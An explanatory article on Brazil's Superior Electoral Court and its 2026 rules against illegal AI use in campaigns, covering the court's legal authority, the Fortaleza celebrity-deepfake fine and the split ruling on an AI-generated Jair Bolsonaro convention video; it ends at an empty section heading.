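# Brazil's electoral court and its measures against illegal AI in the 2026 elections

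## The court, its power to make rules, and the measures of 2026

The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) is Brazil's highest electoral court. It writes the detailed rules for election campaigns, runs the elections, and judges the resulting disputes. For the general elections of October 2026, its rules on artificial intelligence banned some AI-made campaign material, required labels on the rest, and put duties on social networks, messaging services, search engines and chatbots. "Illegal AI" here means a use of AI that breaks one of the court's rules.

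Most of those rules are in Resolution 23.610 of 2019, the TSE's standing rules on campaign advertising, which the court amends before each election. The court adopted the main articles on AI in two batches, the first in 2024 and the second on 2 March 2026 in Resolution 23.755 (the March resolution). In July 2026 the court's president added agreements with platforms and an order on how large platforms had to document their compliance.

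Brazil's 2026 general election was held to elect the president, governors, senators, and federal, state and district representatives (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The first round was on 4 October, and 25 October was reserved for runoffs, which Brazil holds for president and governor when no candidate wins more than half of the valid votes. The Rio Times' *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote* put the sitting president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, within one point of Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in the presidential race.

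In the court's rules, electoral advertising (*propaganda eleitoral*) is communication meant to win votes for a candidate or take votes away from one. Candidates may not start it before 16 August of the election year. Synthetic content is any image, sound, video or text made or altered with AI or equivalent technology. A deepfake, in these rules, is synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy. A provider (*provedor de aplicação*) is any company that offers an internet service, such as a social network or a chatbot. Boosting is paying a provider to show content to more people.

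### Seven judges with three jobs

Article 119 of the Constitution gives the TSE at least seven members. The Supreme Federal Court, which has the last word on the Constitution, elects three of its own justices by secret ballot. The Superior Court of Justice, the top court for ordinary federal law, elects two of its judges in the same way. The president of the Republic picks two lawyers from six names that the Supreme Court puts forward. Members serve two years and may serve a second term. The TSE's president is always one of the Supreme Court justices, as Rede Onda Digital's *Nunes Marques assume vice-presidência do TSE e comandará a eleição presidencial* explains.

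*Tema eleitoral* (2026), a reading list on AI and elections from the TSE's library, names the court's seven members under its new president. Kassio Nunes Marques (president), André Mendonça (vice-president) and Dias Toffoli came from the Supreme Court. Antonio Carlos Ferreira and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva came from the Superior Court of Justice, and Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha held the lawyers' seats. All except Toffoli had voted on the March resolution.

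Cármen Lúcia was president of the court at the March vote, with Nunes Marques as her vice-president, but he replaced her before the campaign. On 14 April, Viva (2026) reported that he would take over at the end of her term and that no date had been set for the ceremony. The TSE's (2026) gazette record of a virtual session held from 29 May to 8 June lists him as president. According to The Rio Times, his colleagues elected him in a symbolic vote, and he became the first Jair Bolsonaro appointee to lead the court. His appointment by Bolsonaro is relevant because the best-known AI dispute of the campaign concerned a synthetic Jair Bolsonaro.

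Brazil gives the same judges responsibility for campaign rules, election logistics and election lawsuits, which few countries do. The arrangement dates from 1932, when a new Electoral Code transferred the running of elections from politicians, who until then had certified their own victories, to a specialised branch of the judiciary. Iannuzzi, Santos and Souza (2026), in *A inteligência artificial e a proteção da vontade do eleitor*, an academic defence of the TSE's powers, call the structure singular internationally. They argue that the rule-making follows from the other two jobs, because whoever runs a national election needs uniform instructions that fit the circumstances of each vote.

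The arrangement is quick, and it lets the judges who hear the cases fix the rules. It also means that when a lawsuit depends on an unclear word, the judges are interpreting a word they chose themselves. This happened in the middle of the 2026 campaign. Ribeiro (2026) reports in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* that the court settled on a definition of "deepfake" and found that the election's most talked-about alleged deepfake fell outside it.

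### What the law allows the court to write

The TSE's resolutions need a basis in statute because the court is not a legislature. The opening lines of its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) cite article 23, IX, of the Electoral Code and articles 57-J and 105 of Law 9.504 of 1997, the general law on elections.

The TSE's power to make rules comes mainly from Article 105 of the election law, which allows the court to issue all the instructions needed to carry out the law faithfully. It must do so by 5 March of the election year, after hearing the political parties in public. Under limits that Congress added in 2009, the instructions must be regulatory in character and may not restrict rights or create penalties other than those in the law itself.

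The Electoral Code's provision is older and looser, and gives the court a general power to issue instructions for carrying out the Code. Article 57-J, from 2017, is the newest of the three provisions and the most useful to the court here. In it, Congress told the TSE to regulate the law's provisions on internet campaigning according to the technological tools that exist at the time of each election.

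### The dispute over the AI rules

The case against the AI rules starts from the wording of article 105. Law 9.504 does not mention generative AI. The March resolution forbids anyone to publish new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, even if the content is properly labeled and breaks no other rule. This is hard to describe as anything but a restriction on what people may say. The resolution also lets a judge shift the burden of proof onto a person accused of misusing AI, makes providers jointly liable for certain synthetic content that they fail to take down, and bars chatbots from recommending candidates even to users who ask. A provider that does not file a compliance plan explaining how it will meet each of its duties cannot obtain the accreditation and registration set out in the court's rules. This is not a fine,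 but it might have much the same effect on a company that is shut out of a line of business.

Under article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of the law taking effect. The March resolution took effect on publication, seven months before the first round. Article 16 therefore prevents it from applying to the 2026 elections if it makes new law, but not if it only spells out existing law.

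Iannuzzi and colleagues base their reply largely on the need for rules. They argue that legislation lags behind technology and that convincing fakes endanger voters' free choice, so the court has to fill the gap. They regard the resulting rules as a guarantee of free persuasion and reject the word "censorship". This is a good argument for having rules but a weaker one for the TSE's authority to write them, because article 105 makes no exception for when Congress is slow to legislate.

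The better reply rests on the text of the law. Article 57-J requires the court to keep internet campaign rules current with technology, and a rule on AI-made campaign videos seems to be what Congress asked for. Parts of the criminal law also support the court. The March resolution restates article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to produce, offer or sell a video with untrue content about parties or candidates. A ban on deceptive deepfakes therefore resembles a prohibition already in statute. The 72-hour ban on labelled content has weaker statutory support, because a labelled video need not deceive anybody. The chatbot rule has the weakest, because a chatbot answering one user's question is not obviously campaigning, although the court placed the ban in its article on internet advertising.

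The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against earlier TSE resolutions. In 2014 it struck down a resolution that had redistributed seats in the Chamber of Deputies among the states, holding that the Constitution leaves that subject to Congress. A 2022 case, ADI 7.261, concerned a resolution much closer to the 2026 measures. Ten days before that year's presidential runoff, the TSE had adopted Resolution 23.714, which let its president extend an existing removal order to identical copies of false content and set heavy hourly fines for platforms that were slow to obey. The prosecutor-general argued that the TSE had invented prohibitions and penalties that only Congress could create. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution and later dismissed the challenge. It treated the resolution as a way of organising the TSE's police power over campaign advertising, which lets electoral judges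 stop irregular advertising without waiting for a lawsuit.

A more recent Supreme Court ruling helps the TSE indirectly. It reinterpreted the general law on platforms' liability for what users post, but made an exception for electoral legislation and the TSE's normative acts. A bulletin of the federal appeals court TRF6 (2026) reproduces the wording. *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a research report from the Brasília law school IDP, treats the exception as preserving a separate electoral regime. Mendonça and Nunes Marques, who now lead the TSE, were in the minority on part of the Supreme Court's ruling.

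These precedents make it unlikely that the Supreme Court would strike down the AI rules as a whole. Three of its eleven justices sit on the TSE at any time, and the court has already accepted an aggressive resolution that came long after the March deadline. But the 2022 case was about copies of content that judges had already found false. It does not settle whether the TSE may forbid labelled content that is not false, or restrict what chatbots may answer.

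Civil society groups have mostly argued about the content of particular rules. Artigo 19 (2026), a freedom-of-expression organisation, reviewed the March resolution point by point. It listed the longer blackout, the reversed burden of proof and the liability of providers under reservations and problems, but not the chatbot ban or the compliance plans.

Congress could have ended the argument by legislating. When the TSE wrote its 2024 rules, MundoCoop, a trade publication, attributed them to Congress's inaction on AI. The Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2.338 of 2023, in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The court's library lists the March resolution as the current rule on AI in campaign advertising.

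### How the March resolution came about

Work began on 15 December 2025, when Cármen Lúcia put Nunes Marques in charge of revising the standing resolutions. He had a working group from across the court, including staff from its programme against disinformation and a liaison to the national data protection authority. Regional electoral courts sent suggestions through an online system. The court held a public hearing on the draft on 4 February 2026. It also held a separate hearing in the Amazonian city of Belém, the first of its kind, to gather Indigenous peoples' views on the election rules.

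In his written vote, Nunes Marques counted 326 contributions on the advertising rules from the hearing and the online system. Only one other resolution drew more. The version he brought to the full court included some of these contributions, along with amendments from the electoral prosecutor's office and every member of the bench.

Nunes Marques was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a case and votes first. He opened his vote by denying that the changes were a package to threaten and punish campaigners. His first examples were looser rules for leaflets in public squares and for political speech at universities. He reasoned that campaigning in the "real world" deserved more freedom because algorithms cannot manipulate it. He wanted firm limits on digital campaigning, and singled out the 72-hour ban, the joint liability of providers and the chatbot rule. He credited the compliance plans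 above all to Gilmar Mendes, Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques.

On 2 March Cármen Lúcia asked for objections, heard none, and declared the resolution approved unanimously, three days before the deadline. It was one of 14 resolutions for the 2026 elections, according to Artigo 19.

### Who approved what in July

The July measures came from the court's presidency. On 16 July, Nunes Marques met representatives of seven companies, including Meta, X and Google Brasil, and the companies signed memoranda, which are cooperation agreements (Correio Braziliense, 2026). According to the preamble of the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento* with Google, the company has joined the court's standing programme against disinformation and wishes to collaborate.

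Eleven days later Nunes Marques issued Portaria 463, the July order. A *portaria* is an administrative order, and this one was issued on the authority of the court's president alone. The text that the TSE (2026) published on 30 July cites only article 125-B of Resolution 23.610 as the source of that power. That article, which the full court added in March, requires providers to draw up compliance plans and leaves the terms, deadlines and guidelines to the president.

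In March, all seven judges approved the duty to file a plan. In July, one of them issued two acts, without a vote of the full court, that set out what the plans had to contain and which companies had to file. The main prohibitions on AI were in force before both acts.

The order raises the article 105 question again, on a smaller scale, because it appeared almost five months after the deadline for instructions and decided matters of substance, including who was bound. The court can answer that the obligation itself met the deadline and that the order only fills in details. The Supreme Court would probably accept that argument, since it tolerated the October 2022 resolution.

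### Timeline

- **27 February 2024:** The TSE approves its rules on AI and deepfakes for that year's municipal elections.
- **4 February 2026:** The court holds a public hearing on the draft advertising rules, which draw 326 contributions in all.
- **2 March 2026:** The full court unanimously approves the March resolution.
- **Mid-April to early June 2026:** The presidency passes from Cármen Lúcia to Nunes Marques.
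- **16 July 2026:** Seven companies sign agreements with the court.
- **27 July 2026:** Nunes Marques issues the July order on compliance plans.
- **16 August 2026:** Campaign advertising begins, a Sunday start that O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) noted.
- **1 September 2026:** The court rules on the deepfake ban, with more than 50 cases potentially affected, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).
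- **4 October 2026:** Brazilians vote in the first round.
- **25 October 2026:** Date set for any runoffs.

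## The deepfake ban and the Fortaleza mayoral video

The TSE's ban on deepfakes is in article 9-C of Resolution 23.610, which the court added in February 2024 for that year's municipal elections and kept for 2026. The article's opening sentence bans fabricated or manipulated campaign content that spreads false or decontextualised facts and could harm the election. Its first paragraph bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy, even if the person shown agreed to them. In May 2026 the court applied that paragraph to a video in which Barack Obama and Taylor Swift appeared to back a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, the capital of the north-eastern state of Ceará. It ruled that the ban applied without proof that the video could mislead voters.

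### The wording of article 9-C

The two bans, as they stand in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), differ at almost every point.

| | Opening ban | Deepfake paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Any | Audio, video or both |
| How it was made | Fabricated or manipulated | Generated or manipulated digitally |
| What it conveys | Facts that are notoriously untrue or out of context | The image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person |
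| Link to the election | Could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the process | Use to harm or favour a candidacy |
| Permission | Not mentioned | Makes no difference |

The format matters because synthetic content can also be a still image or text. A fake photograph of a rival in handcuffs is synthetic content but not a deepfake, so it is illegal under article 9-C only if it meets the conditions of the opening ban.

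Because the test is digital generation rather than the use of AI, ordinary editing software can produce a deepfake in this sense, but a human impersonator cannot. The resolution defines synthetic content as material that technology has generated or "significantly" modified. Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, an article in the TSE's journal, point out that the resolution never explains "significantly" and expect disputes over the term.

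The ban applies whether the person depicted is living, dead or fictitious, so its wording covers an invented voter with a computer-generated face as well as a deepfake of a president.

The ban's wording on purpose is *para prejudicar ou para favorecer candidatura* ("to harm or to favor a candidacy"), so it covers helping a candidate as well as hurting one. The phrase most naturally refers to what the content is for, and a clip that wins no votes can still be meant to win them. Under article 3-C, the rules in article 9-C also apply, so far as they fit, to political content published outside the campaign period.

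The deepfake paragraph does not expressly require deceit. Unlike the opening ban, it does not refer to untrue facts or require that the content could do damage. Only the term "deep fake", in brackets at the end, suggests deceit. Leite and Azeredo quote a definition from two other scholars under which a deepfake is realistic enough to fool an unwary observer. A lawyer who wants a narrower ban can argue that the bracketed term adds this requirement. The term can also be read as just a name for what the preceding words describe.

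### How the ban became absolute

The draft that the TSE took to a public hearing on 25 January 2024 dealt with manipulated content through labels and a prohibition on spreading falsehoods, with no separate ban on deepfakes. The TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) lists the public's suggestions and the decision of the rapporteur, Cármen Lúcia, on each. She accepted one that proposed a flat ban on synthetic human images and sounds in campaign audio and video.

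She rejected several milder versions. Two would have banned only fakes meant to pass as real. Another would have allowed deepfakes with a prominent warning at the start, and another would have allowed synthetic content about third parties who had expressly consented. She partly accepted a text that banned using the image or voice of anyone, alive or dead, without permission. The final paragraph covers the living and the dead but has no exception for permission.

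The table gives no reasons for individual verdicts, and Cármen Lúcia wrote that some of the 243 suggestions she rejected just repeated the draft. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence of what the court intended. But these rejections all suggest the same intent, and in her written vote she called the rule a *vedação absoluta*, an absolute prohibition. TSE records show that the only dissent that day, a partial one by Floriano de Azevedo Marques, concerned a different article.

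### Evandro Leitão's celebrity endorsements

Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a video on his TikTok profile in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo each seemed to endorse him. The video used AI to alter their speech so that they said a slogan that literally means "Closed with Leitão", or roughly that the speaker is firmly on his side. The complaint against him alleged a deepfake and undisclosed use of AI. It also alleged campaigning in a foreign language and artificially creating "mental states" in voters, both of which the Electoral Code has long prohibited.

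A first-instance judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The regional electoral court of Ceará cancelled the fine, holding that it was impossible to conclude that the video could favour or harm the candidacy. At the TSE, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, sitting alone as rapporteur, restored the fine. Leitão appealed to the full court, where all seven judges voted against him in an online session that ended on 8 May 2026, according to the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

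His lawyers argued that article 9-C targets subtle manipulation that spreads plainly false information, and that the video was crude, humorous and easy to recognise as a joke. They cited a Supreme Court ruling that freedom of expression protects satire and exaggeration as well as truthful speech. They also argued that the article's paragraphs depend on its opening sentence, and that a deepfake is therefore illegal only if it also spreads false facts that could harm the election.

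Villas Bôas Cueva answered that the deepfake paragraph has an "objective nature", meaning that the offence is complete once a campaign has digitally falsified content for electoral purposes, with no need to prove that the result could mislead a voter. He cited two 2025 decisions by single TSE judges. André Mendonça had upheld a fine over a video in which Donald Trump seemed to support a coalition's candidate, and Azevedo Marques had upheld a ruling against a deepfake on Instagram in the state of Pernambuco.

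Leitão also objected on procedural grounds. The case had reached the TSE by a special appeal, which is limited to questions of law, and the court's own Precedent 24 bars it from re-examining facts and evidence. His lawyers said that the regional court had found no offence and that the TSE had replaced that finding with its own view of the facts. The TSE replied that it had not changed the regional court's account. Both courts agreed on who appeared in the video, how their speech had been altered and where Leitão had posted it. They disagreed over which legal test to apply to those facts, and an appeal court may correct a lower court's choice of test.

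This reasoning is persuasive, but the written vote leaves out a step. The passage quoted from the Ceará judgment is about whether the video could help or hurt Leitão, while the TSE's answer is about whether the video needed to be able to deceive. That answer rebuts the Ceará finding only if "to favour a candidacy" refers to the content's aim, not its effect. That is probably the right reading, and a candidate who posts fake endorsements of himself on his own profile has an obvious aim. But Villas Bôas Cueva did not explain this, and he did not discuss the Supreme Court's ruling on satire or the argument from the structure of the article.

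Leitão's view that the deepfake paragraph only illustrates the ban on falsehoods has some support in Brazilian drafting rules, which treat the paragraphs of an article as additions or exceptions to its opening sentence. But a second, independent prohibition is also an addition, and if the paragraph covered only deepfakes that already broke the opening ban, it would prohibit almost nothing new. The drafting history also counts against Leitão's view.

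The fine was based on article 57-D of the election law, which deals mainly with anonymous speech online. The TSE's case law extends the article to abuses of free expression, and article 9-H of the 2024 resolution applies it to breaches of either ban in article 9-C. Leitão asked for a smaller fine, but the court found no grounds to reduce it and noted that the amount was within the legal limits. Article 9-C also provides for the loss of a candidacy or an office, but this case concerned only the fine.

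### How regional courts had read the same words

Leitão's lawyers told the TSE that regional courts had settled on requiring a fake to be plausible, so a crude one did not count. The rulings from 2024 were less uniform. Leite and Azeredo found 310 rulings by panels of regional judges between March and December 2024 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and examined a selection closely. The courts tended to weigh the seriousness of the falsehood, the quality of the fake, the size of its audience and whether they needed an expert to detect the manipulation.

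Crude editing helped the defence in some cases and hurt it in others. In Icatu, a town in Maranhão, a fake newsflash showed the television presenter William Bonner announcing that the town's councillors had turned up after being missing for more than three years. The regional court allowed it as humour without sophisticated manipulation. In another Maranhão case, the same court accepted that lawyers might find a doctored video clumsy, but ruled against it because it had circulated in a town of about 45,000 voters with varying levels of education. In Pernambuco, judges treated clumsy voice-overs as evidence for the prosecution because the editing was so poor that nobody needed an expert to detect it.

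How widely a deepfake circulated also mattered. The regional court of Sergipe accepted that someone had faked the voice of a mayoral candidate to make him praise an opponent, but it found no breach because there was no sign that the video had spread widely beyond WhatsApp groups.

The regional court of Paraíba, TRE-PB, ruled on a case similar to Leitão's. It upheld a fine on a candidate who had published an unlabelled AI video faking a public figure's support, and its summary described the video as meant to mislead voters about that support. Leitão won in Ceará because his judges saw no effect on the race. On the TSE's reading, neither deception nor an effect on the race is needed to establish the offence.

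### What the strict reading covers

The interpretation of the ban in the Leitão case makes a large amount of harmless material illegal. A candidate who has lost her voice may not use a synthetic copy of it to read out her programme if the recording is meant to win votes. A party may not animate a dead founder to praise its candidate, even with the family's consent. A parody that no reasonable viewer would think is real is illegal if it is meant to damage a candidacy, even if it is labelled. Leitão's video was flattering, obviously artificial and posted by the man it was meant to help.

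Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, make the most detailed case against a ban this wide. All three belong to ABRADEP, an academy of electoral-law specialists that sent their proposals to the TSE for its February 2026 hearings. They object that the ban covers avatars, dubbing and clones that candidates use to cut costs and make campaigns more accessible, even where nobody intends to deceive. They also argue that it conflicts with article 9-B, which allows AI-made campaign content if it is labeled. Both the ban and article 9-B cover creating, replacing and altering images or sound, and the resolution gives no practical test for distinguishing permitted content from prohibited content, so each side in a lawsuit can rely on the article that suits it.

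The rules conflict most over fictitious people. Article 9-B regulates avatars that speak for a campaign and prohibits them from simulating a conversation with the candidate or another real person, which implies that an invented, labelled avatar is lawful. The deepfake paragraph, taken literally, prohibits that avatar in any video meant to win votes. Labels in video would then apply to little more than scenery, objects and minor alterations.

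The ban also has a weaker basis in statute because it covers fakes that could deceive nobody. The Electoral Code makes it a crime to spread campaign falsehoods, which gives little support for banning such fakes.

The main argument for the strict reading is that judges can apply it quickly and consistently. Speed matters because the official campaign before the first round lasts seven weeks. A test of deceit requires judges to guess whether a clip will deceive voters, and the Maranhão cases show how much those guesses can differ. A fake that looks crude on a large screen may look real on a phone, and a joke can lose its context when people forward it. Even under the strict rule, someone must still prove that the material is synthetic. In Minas Gerais, the regional court overturned a judgment against a council candidate because no expert had examined the audio.

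The ban on deepfakes made with consent has a separate justification. Consent protects the person whose face or voice a campaign uses, but voters may still believe that a speech took place when it did not. Coura and colleagues accept this part of the ban, arguing that simulating a real person's identity damages the authenticity of democratic debate and that an exception for consent would lead people to give permission under pressure or for tactical reasons.

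Their proposed text would drop fictitious people from the deepfake ban and prohibit simulating real people by manipulating existing material, with or without their consent. The ban would apply even to candidates who clone themselves, so it would prohibit some of the cheap and accessible uses whose loss they regret. It would also depend on whether the maker had reused existing recordings, although they concede that viewers can no longer tell such content from wholly new AI output. Finally, it would cover only content that could benefit or harm a candidacy, and under that condition the Ceará court's finding would have been a real defence for Leitão.

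There is a good case for a strict rule on depicting real people, because the burden on campaigns is modest when the candidate or a genuine supporter can usually record the message in person. The case is much weaker for invented characters, who have no identity to steal and can be labeled as artificial. The court still kept fictitious people in the ban in March 2026. It narrowed the meaning of "deepfake" only in September, four months after the Leitão judgment, when it ruled on the synthetic Jair Bolsonaro.

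## The AI-generated Bolsonaro and the court's definition of a deepfake

On 1 September 2026 the TSE ruled that synthetic audio or video is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to resemble a genuine recording, and that the ban on deepfakes covers only electoral advertising. The case concerned an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro that endorsed his son Flávio for president at a party convention in July. The court voted four to three against punishing Flávio, because the majority did not regard the endorsement as electoral advertising. It therefore did not have to decide whether a realistic fake still counts as a deepfake if viewers are told it is fake.

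### The convention video and the lawsuit

When the Liberal Party (PL) met in São Paulo on 25 July to nominate Flávio, it played a video in which AI reproduced Jair Bolsonaro's face and voice. The former president could not address the convention himself because he was under house arrest and banned from public communication. He had received a 27-year prison sentence for leading a coup attempt, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reported.

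The script had the simulated Bolsonaro complain of being "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and ask supporters to receive Flávio "with open arms" as a presidential candidate, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). Stanciuc's *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (2026) notes that the avatar also told viewers it was a simulation. Grecchi's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that Flávio's lawyers stressed that the delegates had been warned the video was AI. But people could also watch the convention on YouTube.

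The complaint came from the Brazil of Hope Federation, an alliance of three left-wing parties led by Lula's Workers' Party (PT). It argued that the video was early electoral advertising and broke the deepfake ban, and asked the TSE to order the video's removal. Flávio's side replied that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake, and that a message shown at a party convention is not early advertising. Flávio's side could win the case on the convention argument alone, however convincing the fake was.

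This is because Brazilian parties choose their candidates at conventions held between 20 July and 5 August, before campaign advertising is legal. A convention speech can therefore break the advertising rules only if it counts as early advertising. Article 36-A of the election law generally lets people praise a future candidate before the campaign as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. The fine for early advertising is small for a presidential campaign, at R$5,000 to R$25,000 or the cost of the advertising if that is higher.

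Correio Braziliense (2026) reported on 30 July that Nunes Marques and Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice overseeing Bolsonaro's sentence, had taken opposite views of the video. Nunes Marques suggested that AI campaign material could be acceptable when it causes no harm. Moraes warned that using the technology could breach the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest and add to electoral disinformation.

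They were partly addressing different questions. Moraes had to consider whether a prisoner under a communication ban could use an avatar to get round it, which depends on what Bolsonaro knew and approved. The TSE had to judge the conduct of the party and the candidate. On that question, Nunes Marques's "no harm" standard fitted poorly with the deepfake ban, which expressly covers content that favours a candidacy.

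### Labelled content and deepfakes overlap

Correio Braziliense pointed out that the resolution had no rule on AI videos at party conventions. The older conflict between the resolution's labelling article and its deepfake ban also remained unresolved.

That conflict mattered less when labelled content and deepfakes came from different techniques. People usually made deepfakes by taking a real video and using software to replace the face or voice in it. Coura and colleagues argue that generative AI can now produce the same result without a base video. A campaign can type a description of a governor praising its candidate and get a realistic clip. Because the clip is AI-generated content, a label would seem to make it lawful. But the clip also creates a person's image and voice to favour a candidacy, which the deepfake ban forbids.

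A court can distinguish deepfakes from AI content that only needs a label by subject or by realism. If it goes by subject, any synthetic person used to win votes is a deepfake. That was roughly the effect of the TSE's judgment against Evandro Leitão in May, over fake celebrity endorsements. If it goes by realism, only lifelike material counts. The judges spent August arguing over which test to use.

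### The August sessions and Mendonça's test

Nunes Marques, the rapporteur of the PT federation's suit, called the judges together on 13 August to see whether they could agree before he put the case to a vote. A day later, Fuzeira (2026) reported in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* that they disagreed about the scope of the ban and were unsure how to penalise campaigns that used AI.

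The judges agreed more easily about transparency. On 14 August, they unanimously confirmed an injunction that Mendonça had partly granted in another case under the rules on disclosing synthetic content (TSE, 2026). *TSE debate combate à disseminação de deepfake nas eleições* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court debated deepfakes again on 18 August. It still had not ruled, two days after campaign advertising became legal.

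On 25 August Mendonça proposed reserving the term "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity, according to Fonseca (2026), in *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*. Other synthetic content would generally need only to be identified and labelled. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court is still arguing over what a deepfake actually is*, summarised the test as whether the result could pass for an authentic record, whatever tool produced it.

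Mendonça's proposal would have narrowed the ban, and Borges (2026), in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*, described it as a loosening put to a court without a consensus. It also revived an idea that Cármen Lúcia had rejected in 2024, which was to ban only fakes meant to pass as real. Mendonça's version is easier to apply because a judge can assess realism by watching the clip, whereas the 2024 suggestions depended on what the maker intended.

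The PL video shows a weakness in the phrase "false perception of authenticity," though. The avatar reproduced Bolsonaro's appearance and voice, so the images might well have seemed authentic. But anybody who heard the disclosure knew that Bolsonaro had not recorded the speech. To get a clear answer from Mendonça's test, a judge must first decide whether to assess the clip by itself or together with its warning.

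Nunes Marques then put the case on the court's agenda, as Correio do Povo reported in *Nunes Marques pauta julgamento de deepfake de Bolsonaro*. The court ruled on 1 September, about a third of the way through the official campaign before the first round.

### The definition of 1 September

The judges approved a *tese*, a short statement of law meant to guide later cases. Accounts in the Brazilian press group its conditions in different ways, but they agree on the substance. For the ban to apply, the content must meet all of these conditions:

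- **Synthetic:** Someone produced or manipulated it with AI or equivalent technology.
- **Realistic:** It is lifelike enough to simulate a real record.
- **About a person:** It creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or expression of someone living, dead or fictitious.
- **Electoral advertising:** Someone uses it as electoral advertising.

Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) treats the first three conditions as the criteria for a deepfake and advertising as a separate condition for punishment. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) words the condition about a person in terms of purpose, saying the content must be intended to create, reproduce or alter someone's image, voice or expression. In article 9-C, the relevant purpose is instead to help or harm a candidacy. The advertising condition now covers much of this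 requirement.

The accounts also differ on realism, which could affect the outcome of cases. Meio News describes content that simulates a real record, while Terra describes realism capable of confusing the voter. A judge would examine the clip under either wording, but under Terra's might also have to consider who saw it and what they had been told.

According to Nunes Marques, the definition excludes stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real, technical adjustments to improve picture or sound, and graphic elements such as logos. This partly resolves the conflict over fictitious people, because a campaign can now use a labelled cartoon presenter without breaching the deepfake ban. A photorealistic presenter who does not exist remains a problem, since the definition still covers fictitious people.

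The judges split differently on different points:

| Question | Result | Judges in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deepfake ban apply only to electoral advertising? | Yes, 5–2 | Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques |
| Does streaming a convention online automatically turn support voiced there into early advertising? | No, 4–3 | Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques, Aranha |
| Should the court grant the PT federation's request? | No, 4–3 | Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques, Aranha |

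Mendonça, Toffoli and Ferreira voted with Nunes Marques throughout. Estela Aranha agreed with them that the ban covers only advertising, but she voted against Flávio because she found that the video was advertising. She and the other dissenters argued that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it became unlawful when social networks carried it live.

Villas Bôas Cueva objected more broadly that synthetic content meant to harm or favour a candidacy was a deepfake, whether or not it looked realistic. Azevedo Marques thought the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly.

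Who appointed the justices does not fully explain the result. Jair Bolsonaro had put both Nunes Marques and Mendonça on the Supreme Court, but they needed two more votes, and one came from Toffoli, whom Lula had appointed.

### Why the PL went unpunished

Nunes Marques reasoned that the convention was a closed event for party members and that the video contained no explicit request for votes. In remarks quoted in *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026), he said that political support directed at members is not necessarily advertising directed at the electorate. He did not think the YouTube broadcast changed that, and he did not see the use of AI alone as a sign that the party was trying to get round electoral law.

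The result does not give conventions complete immunity. Under the *tese*, judges must consider a message's content, language, audience and context. A convention video that tells viewers at home to vote for someone could still be early advertising.

Ribeiro reported that the court found the Bolsonaro avatar did not qualify as a deepfake. Terra says that the advertising condition decided the case, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution calls the video a deepfake while reporting that the court allowed it. These two accounts fit the reported votes better. The video imitated a real and very familiar man, so it would be hard to class it with caricatures. The decision is best read as allowing a realistic synthetic person in a particular setting, not as finding the imitation too crude to count as a deepfake.

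The majority's best argument is that using AI did not turn a message to party members into a message to voters. If Jair Bolsonaro had been free and had recorded the same words himself, the PL could have played them to its delegates, and few people would have called it early advertising, because endorsements are part of what conventions are for.

The claim that the event was closed is weak. A party that streams its presidential convention on YouTube presumably wants the public to watch, and supporters at home are voters too. The missing request for votes is also less decisive than it sounds, because Resolution 23.610 lets a judge infer an explicit request from expressions that mean the same as "vote for". Asking people to welcome a presidential candidate with open arms is at least close to such a request.

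TVT News reports that the dissenters thought the AI manipulation should count whether or not there was an explicit request for votes. Article 3-A of the resolution also supports that position. Since 2021, it has treated electoral content published before the campaign as early advertising if the content uses a means or form forbidden during the campaign, even if nobody asks for votes. Deepfakes are forbidden during the campaign, so using one for an electoral message could make that message early advertising, which would satisfy the condition that the majority found missing.

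Article 3-C, which applies article 9-C outside the campaign period "so far as it fits", also poses a problem for the majority. If the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising, and most advertising before 16 August is already unlawful, it is unclear what article 3-C adds. The majority could answer that "so far as it fits" allows the court to exclude internal party business. That reading is possible, but it greatly weakens a rule that the court wrote for the period when the PL showed its video.

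### The change from the Leitão judgment

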